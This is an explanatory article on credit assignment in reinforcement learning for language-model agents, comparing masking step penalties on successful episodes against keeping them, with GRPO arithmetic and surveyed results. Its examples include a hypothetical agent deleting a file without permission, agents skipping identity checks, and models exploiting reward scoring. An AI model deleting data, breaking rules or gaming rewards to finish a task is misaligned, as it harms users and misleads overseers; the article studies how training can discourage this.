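# Masking intermediate penalties when an episode succeeds: credit assignment in agent reinforcement learning

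## How agents are trained by reward, and what masking a penalty means

Masking on success is a rule used in reinforcement learning, which trains AI agents by reward. An agent is a language model that acts through tools. It runs commands, searches, edits files, reads the results and acts again. Many training set-ups reward the agent for completing a task and subtract small penalties for bad steps along the way, such as a failed tool call. Masking on success removes those penalties whenever the agent completes the task. The usual argument for the rule is that steps on the way to a success should not be penalized. Two other views are that the penalties should apply whatever the outcome, and that each step should be judged by what it did.

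To follow the disagreement, readers need to know a little about how agents are trained by reward, and that papers use "masking" for several different operations.

### One episode, ten steps

An *episode* is one complete attempt at a task, from the first step to the final check. A *step* is one action of the agent with its result; papers also say turn or segment. Take a coding agent that receives a report of a bug and works as follows:

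1. It reads the bug report.
2. It opens the test file that the report mentions.
3. It mistypes the command that runs the tests, and the shell returns an error.
4. It corrects the command and sees which test fails.
5. It searches the code for a function name and finds nothing.
6. It opens the module that the failing test uses and finds the faulty line.
7. It deletes a data file that it had no permission to delete.
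8. It rewrites the faulty line.
9. It runs the tests again.
10. It submits the change.

The tests pass, but none of them uses the deleted file, so the final check doesn't detect the loss. Step 4 is a *recovery step*, which repairs an earlier error so the task can proceed.

Suppose the training program penalises steps 3, 5 and 7, which have little in common. Step 3 is a minor error that is soon repaired. Step 5 is exploration. The agent could not know that the search would find nothing, and an empty search at least narrows down where the bug can be. Step 7 is a *harmful step*, one that damages something or breaks a rule whether or not the agent later completes the task; here, the file is still lost even if the tests pass.

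The *outcome reward* is the reward at the end of the episode for success or failure. A *step penalty* is a negative reward on a single intermediate step. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on a pair of coding models, describes a system that combines the two. The reward is 1 if the repository's unit tests pass and 0 if they fail, with a penalty of 0.05 for each step whose tool call ends in an error. Under that scheme, step 3 would receive a penalty of 0.05 and step 7 would receive none, because a deletion that runs without an error is not a tool error. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example here uses a reward of 1 for success and a penalty of 0.1 for each of the three penalised steps.

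### From reward to training signal

The *return* from a given step is the sum of the rewards still to come, that step's own included:

Gₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₙ

where n is the last step. (Many formulas add a discount factor that shrinks distant rewards; set to 1, it drops out.) Over the whole episode the example returns 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Counted from step 4 it returns 0.8, because the penalty for the typo already lies in the past, and counted from step 8 it returns the full 1.

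Whether 0.7 is good depends on what else might have happened. The *advantage* of an action is how much better it does than one would expect from the same situation:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q is the expected return after the agent takes action a in situation s, and V is the expected return from s before the agent chooses, averaged over the actions it might take.

The agent's *policy*, written π, gives a probability to each possible action in each situation. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that the expected return J goes up. The *policy gradient* is the direction of that adjustment:

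∇J = E[ Σₜ Aₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

For each step, the update takes the parameter change that would make the action more likely and multiplies it by the advantage. It then sums these products over the steps and averages the sums over episodes. A positive advantage makes the action more likely next time (praise), and a negative one makes it less likely (blame). An advantage of zero removes the step from the update. *Credit assignment* means deciding how much each step contributed to the result, and so how strongly to reinforce or discourage it.

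The awkward term is V. Some methods train a second model to estimate it. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without one. The model attempts the same task several times, and the training program scores each attempt i against the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (Gᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Every step of attempt i then gets this same number, as does every token (word fragment) within it. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the advantage depends only on how an attempt compares with the others on the same prompt.

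*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) derives GRPO from the policy gradient and identifies two reasons why every step in an attempt gets the same credit. First, if the only reward arrives at the end, the return is the same from every step. Second, GRPO subtracts a single baseline, the group's average, which estimates how promising the task looked at the start, not at step 4 or step 8. Credit therefore differs only between attempts. If all attempts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to training.

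Step rewards also bias the shared number, because it then mixes rewards the agent has already received with rewards it can still influence. Mishra and colleagues show that this bias grows as the episode goes on. In the example, the repair at step 4 is penalized for the typo at step 3, which it could no longer prevent. The problem is more serious in long episodes, where a wrong call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, puts agent episodes at 10 to more than 100 turns and cites one software-engineering set-up that averages about 64.

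If the example is in a group of four attempts at the same bug, and the others are one clean success and two failures without penalties, the returns are 0.7, 1, 0 and 0. The example's advantage is then +0.63, so all ten of its steps become more likely, including the unauthorised deletion. If the other three attempts are all clean successes instead, the returns are 0.7, 1, 1 and 1, the standard deviation shrinks to 0.13, and the example's advantage falls to −1.73. All ten steps then become less likely, including the repair and the edit that fixed the bug.

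Other schemes apply the penalty to fewer tokens. *DeepSeekMath* includes a variant with a reward for each reasoning step, in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for its own step and all later steps. A penalty for the deletion at step 7 would then affect steps 1 to 7 but not the fix at step 8. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* applies the −0.05 penalty only to the tokens of the failing step, while the outcome reward applies to every token in the episode.

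Step rewards can also be positive. In *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Turn-Level Credit Assignment*, Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2025) give a search agent 0.2 for a tool call that runs and 0.5 if the search results contain the answer. They then estimate an advantage for each turn instead of merging all the rewards into one total. Even in this two-turn task, the agent can earn both step rewards and still answer wrongly, or earn neither and answer correctly from memory.

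### The masked return

Let S be 1 if the episode succeeds and 0 if it fails. Let R be the reward for success and C the total of the step penalties, written as a positive number. The ordinary return of the whole episode is

S·R − C

and the return under masking on success is

S·R − (1 − S)·C

In the example, R is 1 and C is 0.3. The tests pass, so S is 1. The ordinary return is 0.7, and the masked return is 1, the same as for an episode with no bad steps. If the tests had failed after the same ten steps, both formulas would give −0.3.

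The masked formula contains only the total penalty C, so success removes the penalties for the typo, the empty search and the deletion together. Masking also increases the reward for passing the tests in an episode that has incurred penalties. Passing adds R to the ordinary return of any episode, but it adds R + C, here 1.3, to the masked return because success also cancels the penalties.

Under GRPO, the mask's effect depends on the group. In the group with two failures, the returns become 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the example's advantage rises from +0.63 to +1, the same as the clean success. In the group where every attempt succeeds, all four returns become 1, so all advantages become zero. Training on that group no longer discourages the repair, but it no longer discourages the deletion either, because only the penalty had done so.

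### Four operations under one name

The masked return is one way to stop penalties from counting against a success. Papers use "masking" for at least four operations, which act at different points between the reward and the model update.

| Operation | Where it acts | What a successful episode loses |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling the penalty reward | On the rewards, after the final check | Penalties already recorded |
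| Charging penalties only in failed episodes | In the reward formula itself | Nothing: no penalty ever applied |
| Zeroing a negative advantage on chosen steps | On the advantage, after the group comparison | Blame on those steps |
| Zeroing the training loss on faulty steps | On the update to the model | Praise for those steps |

A training program can *cancel the penalty reward* by recording penalties as they occur and setting them to zero if the episode passes the final check. It can instead *charge penalties only in failed episodes* by writing them into the failure branch of the reward from the start. The two methods give the same masked return if the cancellation covers every penalty and happens before the program computes any advantages. The results differ if the program cancels only some penalties, such as the one for the typo but not the one for the deletion. They also differ if it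 cancels penalties after computing the group's mean and standard deviation, because those penalties will already have shifted the baseline for every episode in the group.

Some systems do the reverse and apply penalties only when the episode succeeds. *RS-Claw-Evolution* (Ouyang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) trains small models to analyse satellite data with tools. A successful episode scores 10, minus 0.1 for every turn and 0.25 for every error. A failed one starts at −1 and gains partial credit for progress, with no penalty for turns or errors. The ten-step example, with the typo as its one countable error, would score 10 − 1 − 0.25 = 8.75. The penalties are meant to teach an agent that already reaches the right answer to reach it with fewer wasted steps. *TreeFlex* (2026), which trains agents to navigate their own search trees, also applies all its process penalties only to successful attempts.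 Saying only that a method's penalties depend on success therefore leaves it unclear whether they apply to successful or failed episodes.

*Zeroing a negative advantage* leaves the rewards unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues do this in the same system that penalizes errors in successful episodes. When a successful episode scores below its group's average, its shared advantage is negative, and they set that advantage to zero on recovery turns. They define these as turns that follow the last error message and help complete the task. In the all-success group above, the typo would keep its advantage of −1.73, while the advantages of the repair at step 4 and the fix at step 8 would become zero. Whether the deletion at step 7 also gets zero depends on how the program determines which turns helped.

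A method can mask penalties without requiring the episode to succeed. *PACT* (2026), which trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, zeroes negative advantages on the part of the agent's reasoning that states a plan, when a reference solution supports that plan. It leaves positive advantages and the actions themselves unchanged. *RIPPLE* (2026), which trains coding agents, lets valid recovery decisions receive only positive credit, from successes, and invalid ones only negative credit, from failures.

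Masking a faulty step means zeroing its training loss, which usually keeps the step from being reinforced. A successful episode normally has a positive advantage, so GRPO makes every step in it more likely, including a mistyped command. Masking that command removes the reinforcement without penalizing it. *SWE-MeM* (Gao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies this to coding agents that manage their own memory. In successful episodes, it masks steps with invalid tool calls or repetitive content so that the model does not learn these habits. If the final check is the only source of reward, a successful episode cannot score below its group's average, so masking does not remove any penalty. If step penalties also count toward the return, a successful episode can score below average, and masking would then prevent training from making its faulty steps less likely.

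Ouyang and colleagues also use a version of this operation, setting positive advantages to zero on the error turns of successful episodes. Their 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on tasks that it had to plan itself rose from 41.5% to 65.9% after reinforcement learning, but that gain reflects the combined effect of the new reward and both masks. Gao and colleagues' smaller gains also reflect their whole reinforcement-learning stage, which raised the share of software issues resolved from 41.6% to 43.4% with one model and from 58.8% to 60.2% with a larger one.

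Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates recorded demonstrations without any reward, gives a cleaner measurement. *SWE-Lego* (2026) keeps the full demonstration in the model's context but drops the loss on responses that produced an error, unless the error came from reproducing the bug or running the tests. This masking added over 2 points. The result supports not training a model to imitate mistakes, but it doesn't show whether to cancel penalties for them, because supervised fine-tuning has no penalties.

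### Other things called masking

The first loss mask that people training agents encounter hides text the model didn't write, and is unrelated to penalties. It is needed because the record of an episode contains both the model's own words and whatever the tools returned. The rule in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training with reinforcement learning, is to train on the agent's thoughts, tool calls and final answer, and to hide tool results and retrieved passages from the loss. Otherwise, training reinforces text that the model never chose. In the example, this mask hides the shell's error message at step 3 but not the mistyped command.

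Action masking, an older technique, sets the probability of forbidden actions to zero before the agent acts, so the agent cannot choose them. If the designers had forbidden deletions this way, the agent could not have made the deletion at step 7, and there would have been no penalty to mask. But action masking requires designers to know in advance which actions to forbid.

A third use covers episodes that exceed a limit on turns or length. *Video-o3* (2026), a paper on answering questions about long videos, sets the advantage to zero for the whole of such an episode. The agent is then not penalized for failing to finish, even though the episode never succeeded.

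## The case for dropping penalties when the episode succeeds

People who favour masking on success argue that if the tests pass or the answer is right, the agent's path was good enough, because its mistakes did not prevent the result. In the ten-step example, the agent lost one step to a mistyped command and another to an empty search, but it still fixed the bug. They see no reason to train the agent away from an episode that did what its designers wanted.

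That argument is weak on its own, because an episode can be good enough and still leave room for improvement. Supporters add that an agent with an unfamiliar tool often can't know which inputs the tool accepts until a call fails, and the error message may be the best documentation the agent gets. Ouyang and colleagues, who built the satellite-data agent RS-Claw-Evolution, call such errors "often necessary explorations". *KnowCoder-A1* (2025), on agents that query knowledge bases, raises the related worry that step penalties punish exploratory episodes too early, when they could still reach a correct answer.

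Supporters also worry that penalties discourage models from repairing their errors. GRPO penalizes the step that fixes an error along with the error itself, so the model learns, as Ouyang and colleagues put it, that "one should not continue correcting after an error". They expect such a model to stall or give up when a tool fails.

### Do errors on the way teach anything?

Ouyang and colleagues have some evidence that training on repaired mistakes reduces a model's own errors. It comes from the stage before reinforcement learning, when the model only imitates demonstrations. For 12 training tasks, they prepared 1,200 demonstrations without errors and another 1,200 in which the demonstrator makes mistakes, reads the error messages, repairs the damage and succeeds. They then measured how often the trained model's steps ended in an error. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the rate rose from 45.8%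 before training to 57.4% after the error-free demonstrations. It fell to 36.9% after the demonstrations with mistakes, and to 31.6% when the loss on the faulty steps was also masked. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, with an error rate of 53.1% before training, 57.8% after the error-free demonstrations, 23.7% after those with mistakes, and 18.0% with masking.

A model trained only on error-free demonstrations seems to handle its own mistakes badly. But the two sets of demonstrations also differ in other ways. People checked the code in the error-free set by hand, while a larger model produced the other set by working through the tasks itself. Also, as in *SWE-Lego*, the best results came from not imitating the errors, which is little evidence about whether to penalise them.

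*AdaStep* (2026) illustrates the worry about blaming good steps with two attempts at an online shopping task. In both, the agent selects the correct pack size. In one, it completes the purchase in 8 steps, while in the other it goes back to the search results, browses further and finishes in 23. Under GiGPO, a method related to GRPO that also compares actions taken from the same situation, this selection gets an advantage of +3.33 in the short attempt and −1.51 in the long one, because the agent acted differently afterwards.

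But the −1.51 did not come from a step penalty, so cancelling penalties would not change it. GiGPO discounts distant rewards, which gives the selection a lower return when success takes longer, and comparing that return with those of other attempts makes the advantage negative. Keeping negative advantages out of successful episodes therefore requires changing how the advantage is calculated as well as the reward. *AdaStep* does this with a method that gives the selection +1.07 in the shorter attempt and +0.35 in the longer one, so the longer attempt still gets less credit, but its advantage is no longer negative.

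### Trusting the final check over the step judge

Another argument for the rule is that a test suite or a known answer is usually more reliable than a model that grades individual steps. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) studied a process reward model, which is trained to score each step of a solution, in mathematical reasoning. Its scores matched the correctness of the answers fairly well on a standard set of problems, but on harder sets many correct solutions got low scores. Subtracting reward for low-scoring steps during training would therefore have penalised a good deal of correct work.

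Agrawal and colleagues use the step scores only when every attempt at a problem has failed. If some attempts succeed, the final answers alone decide the advantages, and if all succeed, the step scores stay off because the problem is already solved. This keeps a doubtful step score from taking credit away from a correct solution. It also protects failed attempts in any group that contains a success, which masking on success would not do. Average accuracy improved by about 20% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter model. Before training, the smaller model failed every attempt on 45.6% of the prompts in one training set. The improvement comes from giving the model something to learn from problems it cannot yet solve, so it does not measure how penalties affect successful attempts.

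*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also on mathematics, exempts each correct solution from step scores and uses the scores only to rank incorrect solutions against each other. Its main concern is that fluent but wrong reasoning would otherwise earn bonuses, and the exemption is meant to keep correctness dominant.

How far this argument applies to agents depends on where the penalties come from. A model's judgment that a search was pointless may well be wrong, and a passing test is a reason to doubt it. When the penalty is for an error the shell returned, a passing test gives no reason to doubt that the error occurred.

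Success also doesn't prove that the path was good enough, since a single success may be partly luck. Gao and colleagues train coding agents that manage their own memory. In successful episodes, they withhold credit from memory clean-ups that the agent left until its context was nearly full, but they don't penalise them either. The delay did no damage in those episodes, but it could make the context overflow in a similar situation later.

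### Published rules that come close

No published agent system appears to use the strict rule, though some come close. Under this rule, a program records negative rewards for all kinds of bad steps, then sets them all to zero when the episode succeeds.

*SEAgent* (2025), which trains agents to operate computer software, uses a second model to read each finished episode and label its steps. This model gives negative labels only in failed episodes, where it labels the first error negative and the steps before it positive. In a successful episode, it labels every step positive unless it finds that redundant steps begin at some point. In that case, it labels the steps before that point positive and leaves the rest unlabeled.

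In the ten-step example, if the judge finds no redundancy, this rule labels all ten steps positive, including the typo and the unauthorised deletion. If the tests had failed and the judge had picked the typo at step 3 as the first error, the rule would label steps 1 and 2 positive and step 3 negative. It would give the deletion no label, so the deletion isn't penalised in either case.

*Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents that work with text and images, penalizes idling, reaching a cap and looping only in unsuccessful episodes, so that a successful agent can finish early or keep researching as needed. It penalizes repeated searches even when the answer is correct, and it sets the entire reward to zero if the agent makes several tool calls in one round. The reward for a valid episode cannot fall below zero, so the penalties for idling, reaching a cap and looping can remove only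 the partial credit that an unsuccessful episode has earned.

A softer version makes the size of the penalty depend on how hard the problem is. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025), on mathematical reasoning, does penalise wrong thoughts inside correct solutions, by the amount

r = α × (share of attempts at this problem that were correct)

where α is a constant. If 2 of 10 attempts succeed, a wrong thought in one of those two costs 0.2α. If all ten succeed, it costs the full α. The reason given is that a model needs room for trial and error on a hard problem, and much less room on one that it already solves. This seems a better fit to the exploration argument than the strict rule is. If the point of forgiving errors is to let the agent find out how something works, there is little to forgive once it knows.

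Other designers drop penalties whether or not the episode succeeds. *BIRD-RL* (2026), on database agents, rewards only the final solution, with no step rewards or penalties, "to encourage unconstrained exploration" and because extra rewards had led models to exploit the scoring when they debugged queries. *Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation* (2026), on an agent that operates iPhone apps, keeps positive step rewards but gives a wrong action zero. Under this scheme, a long episode full of partial credit can score higher than a short one that completes the task, because step rewards can total 30 while completion adds only 10. A reward of zero can still discourage an action, because an attempt that receives less reward than its group's average gets a negative advantage.

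### A penalty that only failures pay

*Deep But Reliable* (Yang, Xia et al., 2025) gives the clearest example of a penalty applied only when the episode fails. Its model, DRIM, answers questions about small details in large images and can zoom in on part of an image before answering. Models trained only on whether the answer was right tended to guess after a look or two, or to zoom in repeatedly on almost the same spot. The penalty targets the repeated zooming.

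It works on pairs of zooms. For two zoom boxes, the *intersection over union* (IoU) is the area they share divided by the area they cover together, so identical boxes score 1 and separate boxes score 0. With T tool calls there are T(T − 1)/2 pairs, and the penalty is

P = λ × average over all pairs of max(0, IoU − ε)

with ε = 0.5 and λ = 0.2. Pairs that overlap by half or less cost nothing. Suppose the agent zooms three times and the three pairs have overlaps of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3. The amounts above the threshold are 0.4, 0.2 and 0, their average is 0.2, and the penalty is 0.04. The largest possible penalty, for zooming on exactly the same box every time, is 0.1.

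The training program subtracts P only if the answer is wrong and the agent made more than one tool call. The second condition is needed because a single zoom has nothing to overlap with. A correct answer keeps its full reward however repetitive the search was. Because P is the only penalty in the reward, the formula is the masked return from the previous section with C equal to P. Unlike the usual step penalty, P penalizes the whole episode for a pattern across steps, and GRPO then spreads the effect over all the steps.

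Yang and colleagues trained one version with the accuracy reward alone and another with the penalty added, both after the same supervised stage:

| Test set | Accuracy reward only | With failure-only penalty |
|---|---|---|
| VisualProbe, hard | 38.7% | 45.3% |
| VisualProbe, medium | 47.4% | 48.1% |
| VisualProbe, easy | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| V* | 90.1% | 92.2% |
| HR-Bench 4K | 81.8% | 83.3% |
| HR-Bench 8K | 80.8% | 82.9% |

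The penalty helped on every test set, and it helped most on the hard questions. The comparison supports penalising repetitive failures over penalising nothing. It doesn't test the exemption for successes, because no version penalised repetition regardless of outcome. Such a version might have done worse, as supporters of masking would predict, or better, by discouraging wasted zooms in successful episodes too.

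Another possible explanation for the gain is the way GRPO scores groups. DRIM samples 12 attempts per question during training. On a hard question all 12 may fail, and with the accuracy reward alone every advantage is then zero, so the model learns nothing from the group. When the penalty differs among the failures, dividing by the standard deviation turns even differences of a few hundredths into advantages of ordinary size, and the model can learn from the question. This would fit the larger gain on hard questions, and it doesn't depend on exempting successes from the penalty. However, a wrong guess after one zoom incurs no penalty, so in a group of failures it ranks above a repetitive search and level with a wide one, even though DRIM was meant partly to discourage guessing.

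### How a successful episode ends up with blame

Ouyang and colleagues start from the opposite reward, which gives 10 points for a success and subtracts 0.1 per step and 0.25 per error. They then remove some of the resulting blame. An episode that succeeds in 8 steps without an error scores 10 − 0.8 = 9.2. One that succeeds in 14 steps with 3 errors scores 10 − 1.4 − 0.75 = 7.85. Both scores are high, and neither looks like blame when considered alone.

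GRPO scores each attempt by comparing it with other attempts at the same task, and training samples 12 attempts per task. Suppose all 12 succeed, six like the first episode and six like the second. The average reward is 8.525 and the standard deviation is 0.675, so each short episode gets an advantage of +1 and each long one gets −1. Training then makes all 14 steps in a long episode less likely, including the steps that repaired its errors and the one that submitted the right answer.

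A single failure in the group can reverse this. If one of the long episodes fails and earns no partial credit, it scores −1 and pulls the average down to about 7.79. The remaining long successes are then slightly above average, with an advantage of +0.02. So successes get negative advantages mostly on tasks that the model nearly always solves, where the episodes differ only in their penalties.

The system's protection rule combines the two masks described in the previous section, and both apply only to successful episodes:

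| Type of step | Success above the group average | Success below the group average |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Set to zero | Stays negative |
| Recovery | Stays positive | Set to zero |
| Any other | Stays positive | Stays negative |

Ouyang and colleagues argue that without the top-left entry, the model could learn to make errors on purpose. The entry for recovery steps in a below-average success is the one relevant to the case for masking.

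The rule protects only some repairs, because it counts only the steps after the last error message as recovery. Suppose the 14-step episode has errors at steps 4, 7 and 9, with a repair straight after each. The rule sets the advantages of steps 10 to 14 to zero. Steps 1 to 9 keep the full −1, including the three errors, the repairs at steps 5 and 8, and the sound steps at the start.

Ouyang and colleagues tested the parts of their system on one 4-billion-parameter model, using 176 held-out tasks in which the agent had to plan its own work. In the table, "detailed reward" subtracts penalties for steps and errors when the agent succeeds and gives partial credit for progress when it fails. "Outcome reward" depends only on whether the agent succeeds. The counts of solved tasks are calculated from the percentages.

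| Training | Tasks solved | Accuracy | Steps ending in error | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 73 | 41.5% | 31.6% | 17.4 |
| GRPO, outcome reward | 103 | 58.5% | 10.3% | 11.7 |
| Outcome reward and protection rule | 109 | 61.9% | 8.0% | 12.9 |
| Detailed reward, no protection rule | 111 | 63.1% | 7.7% | 13.1 |
| Detailed reward and protection rule | 116 | 65.9% | 6.1% | 12.8 |

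With the detailed reward, the protection rule raised accuracy from 63.1% to 65.9% and cut the error rate from 7.7% to 6.1%. The accuracy gain is five of the 176 test tasks. The standard error of a single score on a test that size is about 3.6 points, so a 2.8-point gap could easily be chance.

Even if the gain is real, it may not come from sparing recovery steps from penalties, because the comparison turns on both masks together. The two rows with the outcome reward help separate their effects. Under that reward, no success can fall below its group's average, so the recovery mask has no effect, and the whole difference between the rows comes from withholding positive credit from errors. With that mask, the number of tasks solved rises from 103 to 109 and the error rate falls from 10.3% to 8.0%. That mask alone did about as much under the outcome reward as both masks did together under the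 detailed one. The masks might work differently under the two rewards, so subtracting one gain from the other would not show how much the recovery mask added. Still, the table shows no sign that it added much.

The detailed reward also kept subtracting 0.25 for each error in a successful episode, in both rows that use it. Adding this reward raised accuracy by 4.6 points without the protection rule and by 4 points with it. That improvement doesn't support masking, but it isn't clear evidence against it either, because the same change gave failed episodes partial credit for progress.

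*Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a model for scientific work, reduces positive advantages on bad steps in successful sessions but leaves negative advantages unchanged. Its list of bad steps includes malformed outputs, repeated tool calls and "unnecessary recovery attempts". Ouyang and colleagues want agents to keep making repairs, while the method in *Intern-S2-Preview* is meant to avoid encouraging needless ones. Both aims could be right, but a training program would then have to tell useful repairs from useless ones, and it can't do that from the session's success alone.

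### Ranking successes without blaming any

The closest thing to a direct test comes from robotics. *Z-1* (2026), by the Zioneer Robot Team, trains a model to control a robot arm in simulated kitchens. There are no penalties for errors here. The robot's successes differ only in how long they take, and the reward for a success shrinks with each chunk of actions before completion:

score = r × γᵈ

where r is the reward for success, d is the number of chunks and γ is a factor of at most 1.

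On one task, moving an object from the stove to the counter, the team compared three ways of training. Ordinary GRPO gave every success the same reward. The second version used the shrinking reward and subtracted the group average as usual, so when every attempt in a group succeeded, the slower ones got negative advantages. The third version used the same shrinking reward, but in all-success groups it subtracted the lowest score instead of the average, so the slowest success got an advantage of zero and the faster ones got positive advantages.

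The third version's success rate rose faster and more steadily than the second's. The second version shortened the episodes sharply but took longer to become reliable. The team's explanation is that penalising slow successes puts too much pressure on the robot while it is still learning to finish at all. This is nearly the same as the argument for masking, and these results give it some support.

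They give less support to the strict rule, however. If masking removes every difference between successes, it leaves nothing to compare in a group where every episode succeeds. Ordinary GRPO treats this task that way, and both of the other versions did better than ordinary GRPO. The best of the three kept the information about which success was better and used it to vary how strongly each one was encouraged.

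The result comes from training curves on a single task, and the third version changes more than the sign of the advantages. Suppose three successes take 10, 12 and 20 chunks, with r = 1 and γ = 0.99. Their scores are 0.90, 0.89 and 0.82. The usual GRPO calculation turns these into advantages of +0.93, +0.45 and −1.39, because it divides by a very small standard deviation. Subtracting the lowest score instead gives +0.09, +0.07 and 0. This removes the negative advantage but also shrinks the positive ones to roughly a tenth of their size, which gives groups that contain failures far more influence over training. The robot learns to finish the task from those groups, so their greater influence could explain the faster rise in the success rate. The experiment has no version that removes the negative advantages while keeping the positive ones at full size.

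## The case for keeping penalties whatever the outcome

The robot's successes in *Z-1* differ only in speed. Supporters of keeping penalties whatever the outcome are concerned about more serious differences. For example, an agent can settle a billing dispute by phoning someone who has refused further calls, or by skipping a bank's identity check. Supporters think such a step should keep its penalty even though it settled the dispute.

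Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, make the fullest case for keeping penalties whatever the outcome. Li works at Pine AI, whose agents make phone calls and handle customer service. The paper starts with *outcome-neutral rules*, which an agent can break and still complete the task, such as calling only in business hours and getting authorisation before acting. These rules matter in themselves, but an outcome reward can't capture them because it is the same whether or not the agent obeys. Li and Shi add that breaking the rules often makes success more likely, since shortcuts reach the result faster. In that case the rules aren't strictly neutral, and training on the outcome alone encourages violations.

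*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test in which this happens. A newcomer moves around a simulated café or shop where the community enforces an arbitrary hidden rule, such as which door to leave by. The shortest way to complete the newcomer's task always breaks the rule. The study trained small neural networks from scratch, a separate one for each rule. Without penalties, two types of network scored 100% and 98.3% on the task in familiar layouts, but only 6.7% and 8.7% of their episodes were both complete and free of violations.

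### A separate channel for the rules

Li and Shi keep the outcome reward and add a rule engine, a program that checks every action against fixed rules, using only the action and the situation just before it. If an action breaks a rule, its tokens get a penalty of −λ. If it meets an obligation, such as making a required identity check, its tokens get a credit of +β.

In the ten-step example, a rule against unauthorised deletions would penalise only step 7. The repair at step 4 and the fix at step 8 would keep all their credit for the passing tests. The complaint that penalties discourage repairs therefore applies to penalties that GRPO spreads over a whole episode, not to this one.

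The training program normalises the rule scores and the outcome rewards separately before combining them, so that neither dominates the other. When Li and Shi instead added the same rule scores to the total reward on a set of four-stage file tasks, the model needed about twice as many episodes to reach the target success rate. However, that result shows how fast the model learns a task, not how well it obeys the rules.

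*SafeDojo* (2026), on training robots safely, gives another reason for the separation. If a program subtracts a safety cost at a fixed weight, an episode with a high task reward can still get a positive advantage after breaking the safety limit. This happened in the ten-step example, where the episode's advantage in the group with two failures was +0.63 despite the deletion. *SafeDojo* normalises reward and cost separately and adjusts the weight on cost during training, raising it while the average cost is above the limit and lowering it otherwise.

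Li and Shi prefer fixed rules to a model's judgment because bad moves are much easier to verify than progress. A program can check whether a call went out at midnight, but it can't easily check whether the call brought the dispute closer to a settlement. They compared a rule-based penalty with one based on a 1.7-billion-parameter model's criticism of its own actions. The critic caught every violation the rules caught, and about 6% of its flags were wrong. Training with the rules resulted in 0.38 violations per episode and a success rate of 0.33, while training with the critic resulted in 0.94 violations per episode and no successes.

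They call the rules decisive on every seed (repeat of the training run), but the spread is wide. The success rate is 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.47 over three seeds, which is what one run at full success and two at zero would give. The critic's failure is clearer than the rules' success. That failure also fits the previous section's concern that doubtful step judgments can do damage even when few of them are wrong.

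### Why a penalty can teach when the outcome can't

GRPO learns only from differences within a group of attempts. Li and Shi write the reward of an attempt as R = O + βΦ, where O is the outcome reward, Φ is the score for the path and β here is the weight on that score. The variance of the reward within a group, which measures how much the attempts differ, is then

Var(R) = Var(O) + β²·Var(Φ) + 2β·Cov(O, Φ)

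The last term, the covariance, measures how much the outcome and the path score vary together. If every attempt in a group succeeds, or every attempt fails, O is constant, so the first and last terms are zero and only β²·Var(Φ) remains. The model can still learn from the group if some attempts broke a rule and others didn't.

Suppose all four attempts at the bug pass the tests and only one includes the deletion. The path scores are −λ, 0, 0 and 0. The usual GRPO normalisation turns these into −1.73 for the attempt with the deletion and +0.58 for each of the others. The outcome contributes nothing, but the rule engine's penalty still makes the deletion less likely.

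Masking on success would remove this signal but keep the penalties in groups where every attempt fails. The two approaches therefore differ only in groups that contain a success, and these become more common as the agent improves. An agent that nearly always completes its tasks would get almost no penalties under masking, however many rules it broke.

The formula shows whether a group of attempts provides any training signal, but not how strong that signal is, because GRPO rescales the differences between rewards. If every attempt breaks the same rule the same number of times, Var(Φ) is also zero. Li and Shi expect attempts to differ early in training, when the model's behaviour is still varied. A model that already breaks the rule every time would need another source of training signal to change.

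The all-failure test used software repair tasks, almost none of which the 8-billion-parameter model solved. The path scores gave credit for running tests and making edits, and penalised rerunning a failed command or leaving an edit untested. The model stayed at about 1.5 productive actions per episode with the outcome reward alone, but reached 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in another with the path scores.

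Part of that rise follows directly from the credit, which rewards productive actions, but the penalised behaviour also fell. Still, no episode succeeded, so masking penalties on success would have removed none of them. The experiment therefore supports step penalties but gives no evidence for keeping them in successful episodes.

### The inaction trap

An agent can avoid every penalty by doing nothing, which Li and Shi call the *inaction trap*. They produced it in a 30-billion-parameter model that writes proofs for Lean, a program that checks each step, by penalising steps that caused an error and giving no reward for completing the proof. The success rate fell to about zero on all three seeds.

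Adding a credit for progress to this penalty let one seed reach full success, but the other two still collapsed. Three versions with no penalty avoided collapse on every seed. The most consistent of them gave the credit for progress only if the proof succeeded. So making a step reward depend on the outcome can be useful, at least for credits.

A failed proof step also differs from a midnight phone call. It is closer to the empty search in the ten-step example, an attempt that might have worked, and supporters of masking want to forgive errors of this kind. The collapse shows that penalising such errors is dangerous when nothing rewards success, but it is weaker evidence about penalties for breaking a rule.

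Li and Shi draw four rules for designing penalties:

1. *Penalise specific actions that a program can check, never a lack of progress.* The cheapest way to take no unproductive steps is to take no steps. This would rule out the penalty for the empty search.
2. *Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act.* The penalty should affect how the agent does the task, not whether it tries.
3. *Pair each penalty with a credit for the compliant action.* A penalty for acting without authorisation doesn't by itself teach the agent to ask for it.
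4. *Make sure that the agent can discover the compliant action and can't game the rule.* Training can't reinforce something that the agent never does, so the method starts with a few scripted demonstrations.

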